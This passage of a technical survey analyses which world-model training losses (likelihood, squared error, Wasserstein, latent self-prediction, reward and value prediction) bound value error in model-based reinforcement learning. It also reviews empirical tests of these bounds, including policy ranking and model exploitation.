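τ takes the place of resets. It is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best, however long the run, under any model in the class. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends in the top right corner. From the opposite corner it needs five successful moves, which take 5.6 steps on average when moves succeed with probability 0.9, so starting there loses 5.6 in expected reward. In the model with success probability 0.01, it loses 500. If the class contains a model in which the robot can never move,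 τ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The assumption therefore excludes traps, which are mistakes that permanently lower the reward the learner can earn. It must hold for every candidate model, not only the real environment. An unrestricted class of neural networks violates it even if the real warehouse has no stairwell, because some setting of the weights predicts one.

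## Which training losses control total variation

The regret theorem assumes that the learner fits its model by likelihood, because the likelihood bound limits the squared TV errors on past data. Engineers often train world models with other losses, such as the distance between predicted and observed states, or the error in predicted rewards or values. Such a loss can replace likelihood in the proof only if a small loss implies a small TV error. If a small loss implies only a small error in value, a weaker guarantee may still be possible.

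In the identity behind the simulation lemma, the error at each step is the difference between the model's expectation of a value function V and the true expectation. The worst case over a class 𝒱 of such functions is a distance between the two next-state distributions:

D_𝒱(P, P*) = max_{V∈𝒱} | E_{s′∼P} V(s′) − E_{s′∼P*} V(s′) |.

If 𝒱 contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this distance is TV. A smaller class gives a smaller distance, which is easier to bring near zero, but it gives no guarantee for value functions outside the class.

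### Squared error between states

A common alternative to maximum likelihood is to train a deterministic model f(s, a) on the squared distance ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖². If the environment is also deterministic, both next-state distributions are point masses. Their TV distance is 1 unless the prediction is exact, so the simulation lemma's TV bound gives no information even when the loss is small.

Even when transitions are random, the KL divergence and TV distance may not shrink as a model improves. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, considered a state that moves by +c₁ or −c₁ at random and a model in which it moves by +c₂ or −c₂. If the possible outcomes don't overlap, the KL divergence is infinite and the TV distance is 1, however close c₂ is to c₁. The Wasserstein distance measures the smallest average distance that probability must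 be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is |c₁ − c₂|, so it shrinks as the model improves.

The Wasserstein distance W is also D_𝒱 for the class of functions with slope at most 1. If the model's value function at step h + 1 has slope at most L_{h+1}, the error at step h is therefore at most L_{h+1} · W. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) adds these up over an episode. With known rewards,

|V_P(π) − V(π)| ≤ Σ_h L_{h+1} · E_{π,P*} [ W( P(· | s_h, a_h), P*(· | s_h, a_h) ) ].

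For deterministic dynamics, W is the distance between the predicted and true states. The sum then reduces to the earlier bound for smooth value functions, and a small squared error does keep that bound small. The same paper calls the slope assumption indispensable, because if the value function has a jump, any displacement, however small, can cause a large loss.

Whether the slope is moderate depends on the dynamics. Suppose that the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance and that one step stretches distances by at most a factor L_P. With discount factor γ and γL_P < 1, the optimal value function has slope at most L_r/(1 − γL_P), as *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) shows. Asadi and colleagues bound the value error of a process with a single action by

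γ · L_r · Δ / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γL_P) ),

where Δ is the largest one-step Wasserstein error, and L_P can be the constant of either the model or the real dynamics, whichever is smaller. With γ = 0.99, a reward that changes by 1 per metre and an error of one millimetre, the bound is 9.9 if the dynamics preserve distances and 0.9 if they shrink distances by a tenth at every step. The largest possible value is 100 if rewards are at most 1.

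If the dynamics stretch distances, a model with a small squared error can still have a large error in value. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives an example where the state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each step doubles the state until it reaches 1. The value of starting from 0 is 0. With γ = 0.99, the value of starting from one millionth is about 83, because the state reaches 1 after about 20 steps and stays there. A model that rounds this state down to 0 has a squared error of 10⁻¹² but misses almost all of the value.

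Squared error causes a different problem in a random environment, because the prediction that minimizes it is the average next state. When the robot tries to move one cell, that prediction is 0.9 of a cell ahead, a position the robot never occupies. The TV error is 1 and the Wasserstein error is 0.18 cells, and more data reduces neither. The predicted value is right only if the value function is a straight line between the two cells. Jiang cites evidence that models trained on raw pixels also generate configurations that the real system can never produce, which a model with a small TV error would rarely do.

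Linear control is a case in which practice and theory agree. The next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ, and the negative log-likelihood is

‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

so minimising squared error is maximum likelihood. The model is now a Gaussian centred on f(s, a), and its TV error depends on how far the centre is off relative to the noise. With σ = 1 centimetre, an error of one millimetre gives a TV distance of 0.04. With σ = 0.1 millimetres, the same error gives more than 0.999. Even then the value functions are quadratic in the state, so their slopes are bounded on any bounded region and the Wasserstein bound still applies.

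Maximum-likelihood training also controls the Wasserstein distance W, because on a region of diameter D, W is at most D times the TV distance. *Look Back* (2026) proves that the expected squared Wasserstein error of a maximum-likelihood world model is at most of order (1 + log|Ω|)/N after N training pairs, where Ω is the set of candidate models. A small Wasserstein distance does not imply a small TV distance, as the point masses show.

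Another way to avoid the stretching factor is to predict several steps ahead directly. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate function for each number of steps. Each function takes the starting state and the whole list of actions. For a fixed list of actions, the error in total reward is then at most the reward's slope times the sum of the prediction errors, however much the dynamics stretch distances. This requires training H functions instead of one.

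### Latent models without a decoder

Predicting every pixel of the next camera image is hard, so many world models first compress each observation. An encoder φ maps a state s to a latent state φ(s), and the model predicts latent states. If the model also has a decoder that turns latent states back into observations, the whole is just another way of writing an observation model, as Jiang notes, and everything above applies. Without a decoder, the usual choice is the self-prediction loss,

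−log P_latent( φ(s′) | φ(s), a ).

The aim is to find a bisimulation, an encoder that keeps exactly enough information to determine the reward and the distribution of the next latent state. Planning with a perfect bisimulation works as well as planning with the full observation. For the robot with flickering lights above the floor, an encoder that keeps only the robot's cell is a bisimulation.

The encoder determines the labels as well as the inputs, so if φ sends every observation to the same point, the next latent state is perfectly predictable. *SJEPA* (2026) proves that, without constraints on the representation, such a constant encoder can minimize its training objective while keeping no information about the observations.

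Jiang shows that the problem remains even if every candidate encoder must represent the reward exactly. For example, suppose the robot's floor has no lights and the data is spread evenly over the 40 state-action pairs. One encoder keeps the cell, and another records only whether the robot is in the top right corner, which is enough to determine the reward. The table gives each encoder's average loss with unlimited data and the best possible latent model.

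| Encoder | Self-prediction loss | Part due to real randomness | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Corner or elsewhere | 0.163 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The second encoder has the lower loss because slips between ordinary cells no longer change its label. Its latent model predicts that pushing right from "elsewhere" reaches the corner with probability 0.1 per attempt, so a policy that always pushes right has a predicted value of 0.52. Under that policy, the robot actually ends up in the bottom right corner and earns nothing.

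The last column ranks the encoders correctly, but a learner cannot compute it from the loss, because the part of the loss due to real randomness depends on the unknown dynamics and on the encoder. Jiang relates this to the double-sampling problem in value-based learning, where a single observed next state cannot give an unbiased estimate of a squared expectation. If the robot never slipped, the cell encoder would have zero loss and the other encoder a loss of 0.157, so minimising the loss would select the correct encoder. The method is therefore better suited to deterministic latent dynamics.

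In practice, engineers compute the labels with a frozen copy of the encoder. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that this provably prevents collapse, at least for linear encoders. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) gives a guarantee for an online learner. In a combination lock, a constant encoder has zero loss until the learner first opens the lock, and opening it can take exponentially long. The paper therefore adds an optimistic term that favors latent models with high predicted value, and subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable part of the loss.

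The proof assumes coverability and an extra function class rich enough to describe how wrong encoders distort the latent dynamics. In one typical case, the resulting bound on the number of episodes grows like 1/ε¹⁴, where ε is the tolerance. It is also unclear whether the loss can be minimised efficiently.

### Predicting rewards

MuZero, DeepMind's system for board games and Atari, trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own policy, without reconstructing observations. Jiang analyses a simplified version, the multi-step reward-prediction loss. The model starts from a recorded state and follows the recorded actions, and the loss is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and recorded rewards. The labels don't depend on the model, but the true model may not have the smallest loss.

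Jiang's example has two steps and two actions, left and right. Whichever action the agent takes first, it moves to state A or state C with probability ½ each. In A, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. In C, these rewards are reversed. A third state, B, gives a reward of ½ for either action. The wrong model differs from the true one only in that the first step always leads to B. The recorded actions are random.

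Both models predict the reward perfectly from a recorded second state, so only the predictions from the first state matter. The true model draws A or C independently of where the agent went. It draws the wrong one half the time, with squared error 1, so its average loss is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½, while the recorded reward is 0 or 1, so its loss is ¼. The loss therefore favours the wrong model even with unlimited data. The policy that goes left in A and right in C has true value 1, but the wrong model gives it ½.

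The true model has a higher loss than the wrong one because its own randomness adds ¼. Averaging over many model samples would remove this extra term, but that would only make the losses equal at ¼, since any fixed pair of actions earns ½ on average in both models. The models differ only for policies that react to the second state, and replaying recorded actions never tests such a policy.

If the dynamics are deterministic, minimizing the loss eventually gives the right predictions, but Jiang shows that it can take exponentially many episodes. In a version of this second example with 20 steps and rewards scaled to [0, 1], every action leads to the same next state, and only the last action affects the reward, which is 0.01 for left and 0 for right. In the wrong model, the state records the actions so far, and the rewards are the same except that going right 20 times in a row gives a reward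 of 1.

The recorded actions are again random, each with probability ½, and only one state occurs at each step. So no policy uses any state-action pair more than twice as often as the data do. The two models predict different rewards only after 20 consecutive moves right, which happens in about one in a million episodes. Until the data include such an episode, the wrong model has the same loss as the true one, but it gives the policy of always going right a value of 1 instead of 0.

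The likelihood loss rules out the wrong model the first time the data include the action "right", because the next state differs from the model's prediction. The reward-prediction loss needs data that cover whole sequences of actions, which here makes the relevant density ratio 2²⁰ instead of 2. Jiang doesn't rule out reward prediction altogether, since a 2023 study by Tian and others justifies a version of it in linear systems with Gaussian noise.

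### Predicting values

A learner that compared expected next values would detect the wrong model in the first of Jiang's examples. Under the best policy, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth ½, so the expected value after the first step is 1 under the true model and ½ under the wrong one.

A value-aware loss averages the squared distance D_𝒱 over the data, for a chosen class 𝒱 of value functions. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the loss is exactly C²W² when 𝒱 contains all functions with slope at most C. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is an early source for this connection. For a smaller class, C²W² is only an upper bound on the loss. A later version of the loss uses only the learner's current value function, so it doesn't need to search over 𝒱.

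A stochastic model's expected value usually has to be estimated from samples, which reintroduces the penalty on randomness. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that the sampled losses, including MuZero's, can therefore be lowest for the wrong model. Suppose the robot's next value is 1 if it moves and 0 if it slips. With one sample, a model with success probability p has an average loss of 0.9 − 0.8p. A model in which moves never fail (p = 1) therefore has a loss of 0.10, lower than the true model's 0.18 (p = 0.9).

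Subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions, p(1 − p), gives 0.09 for the true model and 0.10 for the other. A learner can estimate this variance by drawing as many samples from its model as it likes. The same approach does not solve the double-sampling problem, because the extra samples would have to come from the real environment.

MuZero also trains its value function with its loss, and the correction is not enough for that purpose. Even with a perfect model, the sampled next state is independent of the recorded one, so the values of "moved" and "slipped" are both trained towards the average outcome, 0.9, instead of 1 and 0. The corrected loss constrains only their average. Voelcker and colleagues therefore use the corrected loss for the model and train the value function by ordinary temporal-difference learning, which compares the value of a recorded state with the reward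 and value that followed it.

The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid tasks, but helped less on simulated dog tasks. They also proved that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic latent model predicts the expected next value exactly, even in a random environment. The model predicts a state whose value equals the average, as B does for the value of a fixed pair of actions in Jiang's example. Such a model is accurate for one value function but can be wrong for all others.

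**Value-targeted regression.** Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, put value prediction into an optimistic learner with a regret bound. In episode k, the learner plans with the most optimistic surviving model and obtains value functions V_{h,k}. After each transition it records the number V_{h+1,k}(s′) as a label. It then fits the models to minimise

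Σ ( E_{s′∼P(· | s, a)} V_{h+1,k}(s′) − V_{h+1,k}(s′_observed) )²,

summed over all past steps, and keeps every model whose predictions stay close to the best fit's. Since the learner fixes V_{h+1,k} before the episode, the label's average is the true expected value. The model's expectation is computed exactly, so its randomness carries no penalty.

The decoupling step works as before, except that an input is now a triple of state, action and value function. Let d be the eluder dimension over such triples and N the sup-norm covering number of the predicted expectations. With the total reward scaled to [0, 1], the leading term of the regret is of order

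√( d · H · K · log(N/δ) ),

which has the same form as the likelihood bound. For linear mixtures, where the true model is a weighted sum of d known models with unknown weights, it becomes d√(HK). Ayoub and colleagues allow a reward of 1 at every step, so their theorem has d√(H³K), and their abstract states the looser d√(H³T) for T = KH steps. Their lower bound is √(dK) in the present scaling. Neither the number of states nor near-zero probabilities matter, because the learner regresses numbers and never takes the logarithm of a probability.

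For tables, value-targeted learning has a weaker guarantee than likelihood. The robot's table is a mixture with 400 weights, so the value-targeted bound is about 400√(HK). The likelihood bound, with d = 40 and log N of about 400, is 126√(HK), which implies about a tenth as many episodes. These are only upper bounds, and the ranking can differ in practice. On a small test problem with 11 states where only the first of two choices matters, the value-targeted learner quickly found the right choice although its transition model was poor, while an optimistic learner that estimated next-state frequencies kept exploring irrelevant outcomes. On a five-state chain where the learner must swim against a current, value targets did better than frequency estimates when both learners were optimistic, but worse when neither was.

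### When the reward or the policy changes

A model fitted to values may be inaccurate under a reward other than the one that defined them. In the earlier lamp example, value-targeted regression does not penalise the model in which the lamp never changes, because the colour has no effect on value. If the reward changes so that only work under a red lamp is rewarded, that model predicts twice the true value for an episode that starts on red. A learner that kept its raw transitions could refit the model, but it may have little data on situations that the old reward made unimportant. A model with a small TV error can be used with the new reward without refitting.

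Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured a loss of this kind in a DreamerV3-style model. Four hidden coordinates determined everything relevant to a family of tasks. A linear probe recovered 10% of their variance from the latent state when the model trained on a single value target, and 76.5% when all four coordinates served as targets. Training on one, two, three or four independent predictions made the model represent exactly that many coordinates. When the coordinates were plainly visible in each frame, the model learned them from reconstruction alone, so training on a single value did no harm.

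Value-aware losses also depend on a policy, which changes as soon as the agent starts training in the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* replaces the fixed policy with the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong. Finding that policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the one-step model error as the reward. On simple continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

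Whether a model error matters can also depend on the learning algorithm. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a shopping agent in a text world model, which predicts web pages and labels each purchase as a success or failure. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task. If the world model wrongly labels all eight as successes, the training signal doesn't change, but a single wrong label in a mixed group can change the score of every attempt. Of the 434 groups with at least one error, 422 had a distorted signal.

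False successes also increased during training, from 37 out of 1,024 attempts after 30 updates to 131 after 75, as the agent moved towards behaviour that the world model got wrong. Mao and colleagues then checked a quarter of the groups against the real shop. The success rate was 61.0% when they chose the groups whose scores a check was expected to change most, and 53.5% when they chose groups at random.

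### Likelihood over tokens and discrete latents

Several current world models are trained by likelihood or something close to it. Language-agent world models predict the text of the next observation token by token. DreamerV3 and the related model STORM represent the latent state by categorical variables, each with finitely many possible values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the loss of this model family as pixel reconstruction plus a KL divergence between latent distributions. MuZero and its descendants for continuous control are not trained by likelihood or a close substitute.

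Discrete outcomes remove the problem of the two nearby point masses. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that the Wasserstein distance reduces to TV in a discrete latent space, so the latent loss bounds the TV error in the simulation lemma. However, this error is between latent distributions, and it bounds the value error of the relevant policies only if the latent state keeps all the information needed to predict reward and later transitions. Reconstruction helps to ensure this, but it also makes the model represent irrelevant detail. In addition, the encoder changes during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed state space with one true transition rule.

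DreamerV3 also doesn't fully fit its latent dynamics. It ignores the KL term once this falls below 1 nat, so training can focus on reconstruction. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 1 nat guarantees only a TV error of at most 0.71 per step, so the simulation lemma's bound is vacuous after two steps. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the loss doesn't guarantee that.

For token models, the KL divergence of a whole observation is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. If a web page has 500 tokens and the model's loss exceeds the best possible by 0.001 nats per token, the total KL divergence is 0.5, and the TV error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.5. Guaranteeing a TV error of at most 0.01 would require an excess of at most 0.0000004 nats per token. The training curve does not show this excess directly, because the loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the real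 environment, which is usually unknown.

TV is also a strict measure for text, because it treats a page with one wrong word in an irrelevant product description as completely wrong. *Model What Matters* (2026) therefore computes the token likelihood only on the parts of the next observation that are relevant to the agent's decisions, and weights the training examples by confidence. Training on this likelihood without the weights would control the TV error of the selected parts. That is enough for the simulation lemma if the reward and the later selected parts depend on the past only through the information the model keeps.

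Finally, the theorem applies to models whose log-likelihood is within β of the best in the class, and gradient descent need not find one. In one of Vakalis's environments, predicting the next token well required accumulating a statistic over the episode, which accounted for only about 0.3% of the total loss. The trained model did not learn the statistic, although the same kind of network did when trained to predict it directly. If the loss were 1 nat per token, the missing 0.3% would add up to 3,000 nats over a million tokens, which is many times β for a class of a million candidates. For a network with ten million weights, β is above a billion, and the gap would exceed it only after several hundred billion tokens.

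## Tests of the bounds on learned models

The numerical value of a bound on value error may certify that a model is good enough for a decision, and the bound's formula may show how to adapt the model's use to its accuracy. In tests on trained models, the formulas have been useful, but the numerical values have mostly been too large to certify anything.

### How many steps to trust

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) used a TV bound in *When to Trust Your Model* to decide how much model-generated experience a learner should use. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts k-step rollouts in the model from real recorded states and trains the policy on the results. With k = 0, the learner does not use the model.

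Let ε_m be the model's TV error on data from earlier policies, and let ε_π be the TV distance between those policies and the current one. For rewards of up to 1 per step, the first version of the bound limits the error in the predicted return to twice

γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ).

Going from k = 0 to k = 1 raises this expression by (ε_m + ε_π)/(1 − γ), and every further step raises it again, so k = 0 is the best choice even for a model with no error on its data. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the model's error on a new policy grows as fast as the policy changes.

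Janner and colleagues then measured how fast it really grows. They trained models on datasets of different sizes and tested them on policies that differed more and more from the one that had collected the data. The error rose roughly in proportion to the change in policy, and it rose more slowly when the model had more data. Let ε_m′ be the error on the current policy's own states. With this quantity, the expression becomes

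γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m′/(1 − γ).

An extra rollout step lowers the bound as long as γ^k · ε_π is greater than ε_m′, which gives a reason to use the model. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.02, the best rollout length is about 160 steps. The bound at that length is still about 1,040, which guarantees nothing about the result because no policy can have a value above 100.

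MBPO used rollouts of 1 to 25 steps. On a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a strong model-free method, did after 3 million.

A year later, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained many models of simulated control tasks, planned with each one, and compared its one-step likelihood with the reward it earned. The correlation was often weak and depended on the data used to measure likelihood. They also altered a cart-pole model so that its likelihood stayed high while the planner's reward fell sharply. These results are consistent with the regret theorem, which is an upper bound and cannot rank two models whose bounds both exceed the largest possible return.

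Their finding encouraged work on the value-aware losses described earlier. Other researchers added penalties that keep a policy away from states where the model is uncertain. More recently, researchers have studied whether an inaccurate model can still support a particular decision.

### Ranking finished policies

Engineers often have dozens of candidate policies from different training runs, and testing each one in the real environment is expensive. They can instead run them all in a learned model and keep the one that scores highest. For this purpose, the model only has to rank the policies correctly.

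Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, start from the identity behind the simulation lemma. For known rewards, let b_π(s, a) be the model's one-step error on the value function of π:

b_π(s, a) = γ · ( E_{s′∼P*} V_P^π(s′) − E_{s′∼P} V_P^π(s′) ),

where V_P^π is the value function of π in the model. Subtracting the identity for a policy μ from the identity for π gives

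[ V(π) − V(μ) ] − [ V_P(π) − V_P(μ) ] = ( E_π[b_π] − E_μ[b_μ] ) / (1 − γ).

Each expectation is over its policy's discounted visits in the real environment. The ranking therefore depends on the difference between the two errors. If b is the same constant for both policies, the predicted gap is exact, however large b is.

The usual certificate bounds the two errors separately and adds the bounds, as if the errors always had opposite signs. For example, the robot's direct route has a true value of 0.974, and a slower policy that wastes its first step pushing against a wall has a true value of 0.886. In the model where moves succeed with probability 0.8, the values are 0.852 and 0.655. The model underestimates the first by 0.122 and the second by 0.230, and these errors add up to 0.353. The predicted gap of 0.197 is smaller than that, so the certificate cannot confirm that the direct route is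 better. But the errors differ by only 0.108, which is less than the predicted gap, so the model ranks the two policies correctly.

To bound the difference, Ariq and Ahmad subtract a shared reference error c(s, a) from both policies' errors. If b_π stays within ε_π of c everywhere and b_μ stays within ε_μ, the error in the predicted gap is at most

( ε_π + ε_μ + span(c) · TV(d_π, d_μ) ) / (1 − γ),

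where span(c) is the largest value of c minus the smallest, and d_π and d_μ are the two visitation distributions. The bound is small when the policies visit similar states and the model is wrong about those states in the same way. It still depends on the true dynamics, so a learner needs real data to estimate it.

Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, making a cheetah run and making a two-legged walker walk. They ran three model-free algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO) with three random seeds each, for a million real steps per run, and kept five checkpoints from every run. They then fitted five neural networks to 500,000 transitions and scored each policy with 128 model rollouts of 500 steps. They used 50 real episodes per policy as the reference.

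The model ranked the policies well. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. The model therefore reversed about 19 of the 990 pairs for the cheetah and 99 of the 990 for the walker. The walker's real returns went up to 171.0 and the predicted ones only up to 136.5, so the model got much of the order right despite a large absolute error.

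For pairs of policies from the same training run, the error in the predicted gap was 11% of the sum of the two absolute errors for the walker and 67% for the cheetah. Ariq and Ahmad expected errors to cancel most between checkpoints of one run, because those checkpoints visit similar states. This was true of the walker, where the model reversed the order of 4.4% of same-run pairs and 19.1% of pairs from different seeds. For the cheetah, errors cancelled slightly less in same-run pairs than in other pairs.

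Ariq and Ahmad also tested whether a few real episodes could prove that one policy is better than another. Their method, RAVEL, runs both policies in the real environment, uses the results to correct the predicted gap between them, and puts a confidence interval around the corrected value. Even with eight audits, the largest budget, the intervals settled only 13.2% of decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker. They contained the true gap in more than 99.7% of cases on both tasks, so they were far wider than necessary.

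The formula explains why. Suppose the difference between two policies' errors always lies between −B and B. For K candidates and at most N audits per pair, the interval after n audits extends on each side by

B · √( 2 log(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n ).

With 32 candidates, eight audits and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.8·B. But the assumption already implies that the predicted gap is off by at most B, so about 28 audits are needed to improve on that.

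Starting both policies from the same initial state did little to narrow the intervals. It changed the standard deviation by at most 2.5%, because the model's errors for the two policies were barely correlated (0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker). Different policies soon reach different states, after which their errors in a single episode have little in common. The errors cancel on average over many episodes, which helps the ranking but not an audit with few episodes.

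The model was still useful for choosing a single policy. On the walker task, the policy with the highest model score fell short of the best by 0.069 in normalised return. The policy chosen by fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that estimates values without a model, fell short by 0.131. Two audits reduced the model's shortfall to 0.032, compared with 0.036 for a method that used only real episodes. With eight audits, the method that used only real episodes did better, with a shortfall of 0.012 against the model's 0.018. Ariq and Ahmad had set a target of halving the number of real episodes, and RAVEL missed it on both tasks.

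A larger pool of candidates can make selection by model score worse, since it offers more chances to pick a policy whose model score is too high. As the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies, the loss on the walker task rose from 0.047 to 0.083. On the cheetah task, where the ranking was nearly perfect, the loss fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001.

### Planning against the model

The 45 policies were trained in the real environment. Training a policy inside the model is a harder test, because training favours behaviour with a high predicted value, whether or not the prediction is right. Researchers call the result model exploitation.

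Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define it through rankings. Two transition models P and P′ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair π and π′ with

V_P(π) > V_P(π′) and V_{P′}(π′) > V_{P′}(π).

In other words, one model ranks π above π′ and the other ranks them the opposite way.

Exploitability is provably almost unavoidable on large policy sets. Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the set contains some policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities. Then any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

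The proof compares the gradients of the two value functions. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step can raise one value and lower the other, which gives a reversed pair of policies. If they point the same way everywhere in the set, the two models must rank all policies identically, because a value function is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities and its behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere. For the same reason, considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help.

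But the definition is strict: one reversed pair is enough, however small the difference, and even if neither policy is the one a planner would choose. For example, a robot that takes the direct route in 85% of episodes and stays in its corner in the rest has a true value of 0.828, below the 0.886 of the policy that wastes one step. In the model with success probability 0.8, the order reverses, with values of 0.724 and 0.655 respectively. This would not harm a planner, which would choose the direct route in either case.

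A reversal is not inevitable when the list of candidate policies is finite. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a task with two states and three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition model.

**A safe horizon.** They also define a version with a tolerance ε, in which both models must prefer their own choice by more than ε. If that happens, at least one of the two policies has a value error above ε. The tight simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr limits that error, so it also limits the horizon at which a reversal of this size can occur. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a TV error of at most δ at every state-action pair, no such reversal is possible while the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

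H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, or γ of about 0.91. In practice, γ = 0.99 is common, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. To rule out reversals larger than 1 at that horizon, the TV error must be at most about 0.0001 everywhere. With a tolerance of 10, a tenth of the largest possible value, the limit is only 0.0011.

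The formula is exact in the worst case, but actual reversals can be much smaller. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared one three-state model with four others at γ = 0.9, where no value exceeds 10. Each policy chooses the first action with the same probability in every state. The table also includes a simpler bound, δ/(1 − γ)².

| Second model | TV error | Largest reversal | Tight bound | Simple bound |
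|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same effect | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 | 40 |
| First model mixed with uniform noise | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
| Found by random search | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| Found by random search | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

In the last two rows, the pair with the larger TV error has the smaller reversal. All these models are small tables of numbers that the researchers chose or searched for, so the comparison does not show how large reversals are for trained networks.

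Ariq and Ahmad's experiment provides some evidence on trained networks. They trained ten policies per task for another 500 gradient steps against the fixed model. The average real return fell by 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker. The average predicted return also fell, whereas in the usual account of exploitation it rises. It fell by only 4.6 and 17.5, so the model failed to predict much of the real loss. One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted return went from 371.6 to 372.9.

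The model reversed the order for three of the ten cheetah policies and two of the ten walker policies. Audits with two or four samples detected none of these failures. Audits with eight samples detected two of the three cheetah failures and neither walker failure.

### When to act on a prediction

If a model can be wrong about some comparisons and right about others, an agent needs a test for each decision. *Dual-Frontier* proposes one for an agent that has a reference policy π₀ and a model that recommends another policy π₁. Let e(π) be the simulation lemma's bound on the value error of π. Then

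V(π₁) − V(π₀) ≥ V_P(π₁) − V_P(π₀) − e(π₁) − e(π₀),

and the agent switches only if the right side is positive. Otherwise it keeps π₀ and collects evidence about the model.

Two examples show why the agent should compare the model's error with the advantage at stake instead of setting a fixed limit on TV. In the first example, an agent chooses between two actions and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a good state. The first action reaches it with probability 0.5 in both the model and reality. The second reaches it with probability 0.5 + ε/2 in the model but 0.5 − ε/2 in reality. The TV error is ε, and an agent that plans with the model picks the wrong action for any ε > 0. This lowers its expected reward by only ε/2, consistent with the simulation lemma.

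As in the earlier lamp example, the model in the second example always mispredicts a part of the next state that does not affect the reward, so its TV error is 1. It still gives every policy exactly the right value, because actions taken after the mistake do not affect the reward. A test that uses TV would reject this model.

The test adds up two absolute errors, so it has the weakness that Ariq and Ahmad identified. The robot's floor shows what this can cost. *Dual-Frontier* gives a TV limit for tables that holds for all state-action pairs at once, with failure probability α, after n samples of each:

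√( ( |S| log 2 + log(4|S||A|/α) ) / (2n) ).

In the robot's case, each policy's value error is at most seven times this limit. The direct route's true advantage over the policy that wastes a step is 0.089, so certifying that it is better requires a limit below 0.0063. With α = 0.05, that takes about 187,000 samples of each pair, or 7.5 million in total. Running each policy for about a hundred real episodes would usually show which is better. Collecting the table of samples is worthwhile only if the agent reuses it for many comparisons, which the method allows.

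The controlled experiments used small worlds with 16 states, four actions and horizons of 4, 8 and 12 steps. The models were transition tables estimated from samples. Over 11,520 decisions, the test reduced harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

*Dual-Frontier* also examines how to tell whether the loss from a bad decision came from a poor planner or a poor model. The recorded episodes may fit both explanations equally well, because the difference lies in actions that the agent never tried. In 400 pairs of worlds built this way, guessing the cause from the record was right 50.25% of the time, while identifying the cause after targeted queries about the untried action was right every time.

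**Language agents.** In a further experiment, the agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that had to call software tools correctly. It proposed a call, and a second language model, trained as a world model, suggested a revision and predicted its consequences. On BFCL v4, a benchmark of function calls, the agent succeeded on 69.1% of tasks alone, 22.5% when it always accepted the revision, and 78.1% with the trust test. Averaged over three benchmarks, the corresponding rates were 63.5%, 50.8% and 91.6%, and the best competing rule reached 80.1%.

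The error limit can come from calibration data instead of a TV bound. The designer measures the model's error on past requests and sets the limit at a high quantile, so that the error on a new request of the same kind exceeds it with probability at most α. This bounds the share of all requests on which the agent accepts a revision that is no improvement, but not the share of accepted revisions that are no improvement. If α is 5% and the agent accepts a revision on only one request in twenty, every accepted revision could fail to improve without violating the guarantee.

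### Bounds attached to new systems

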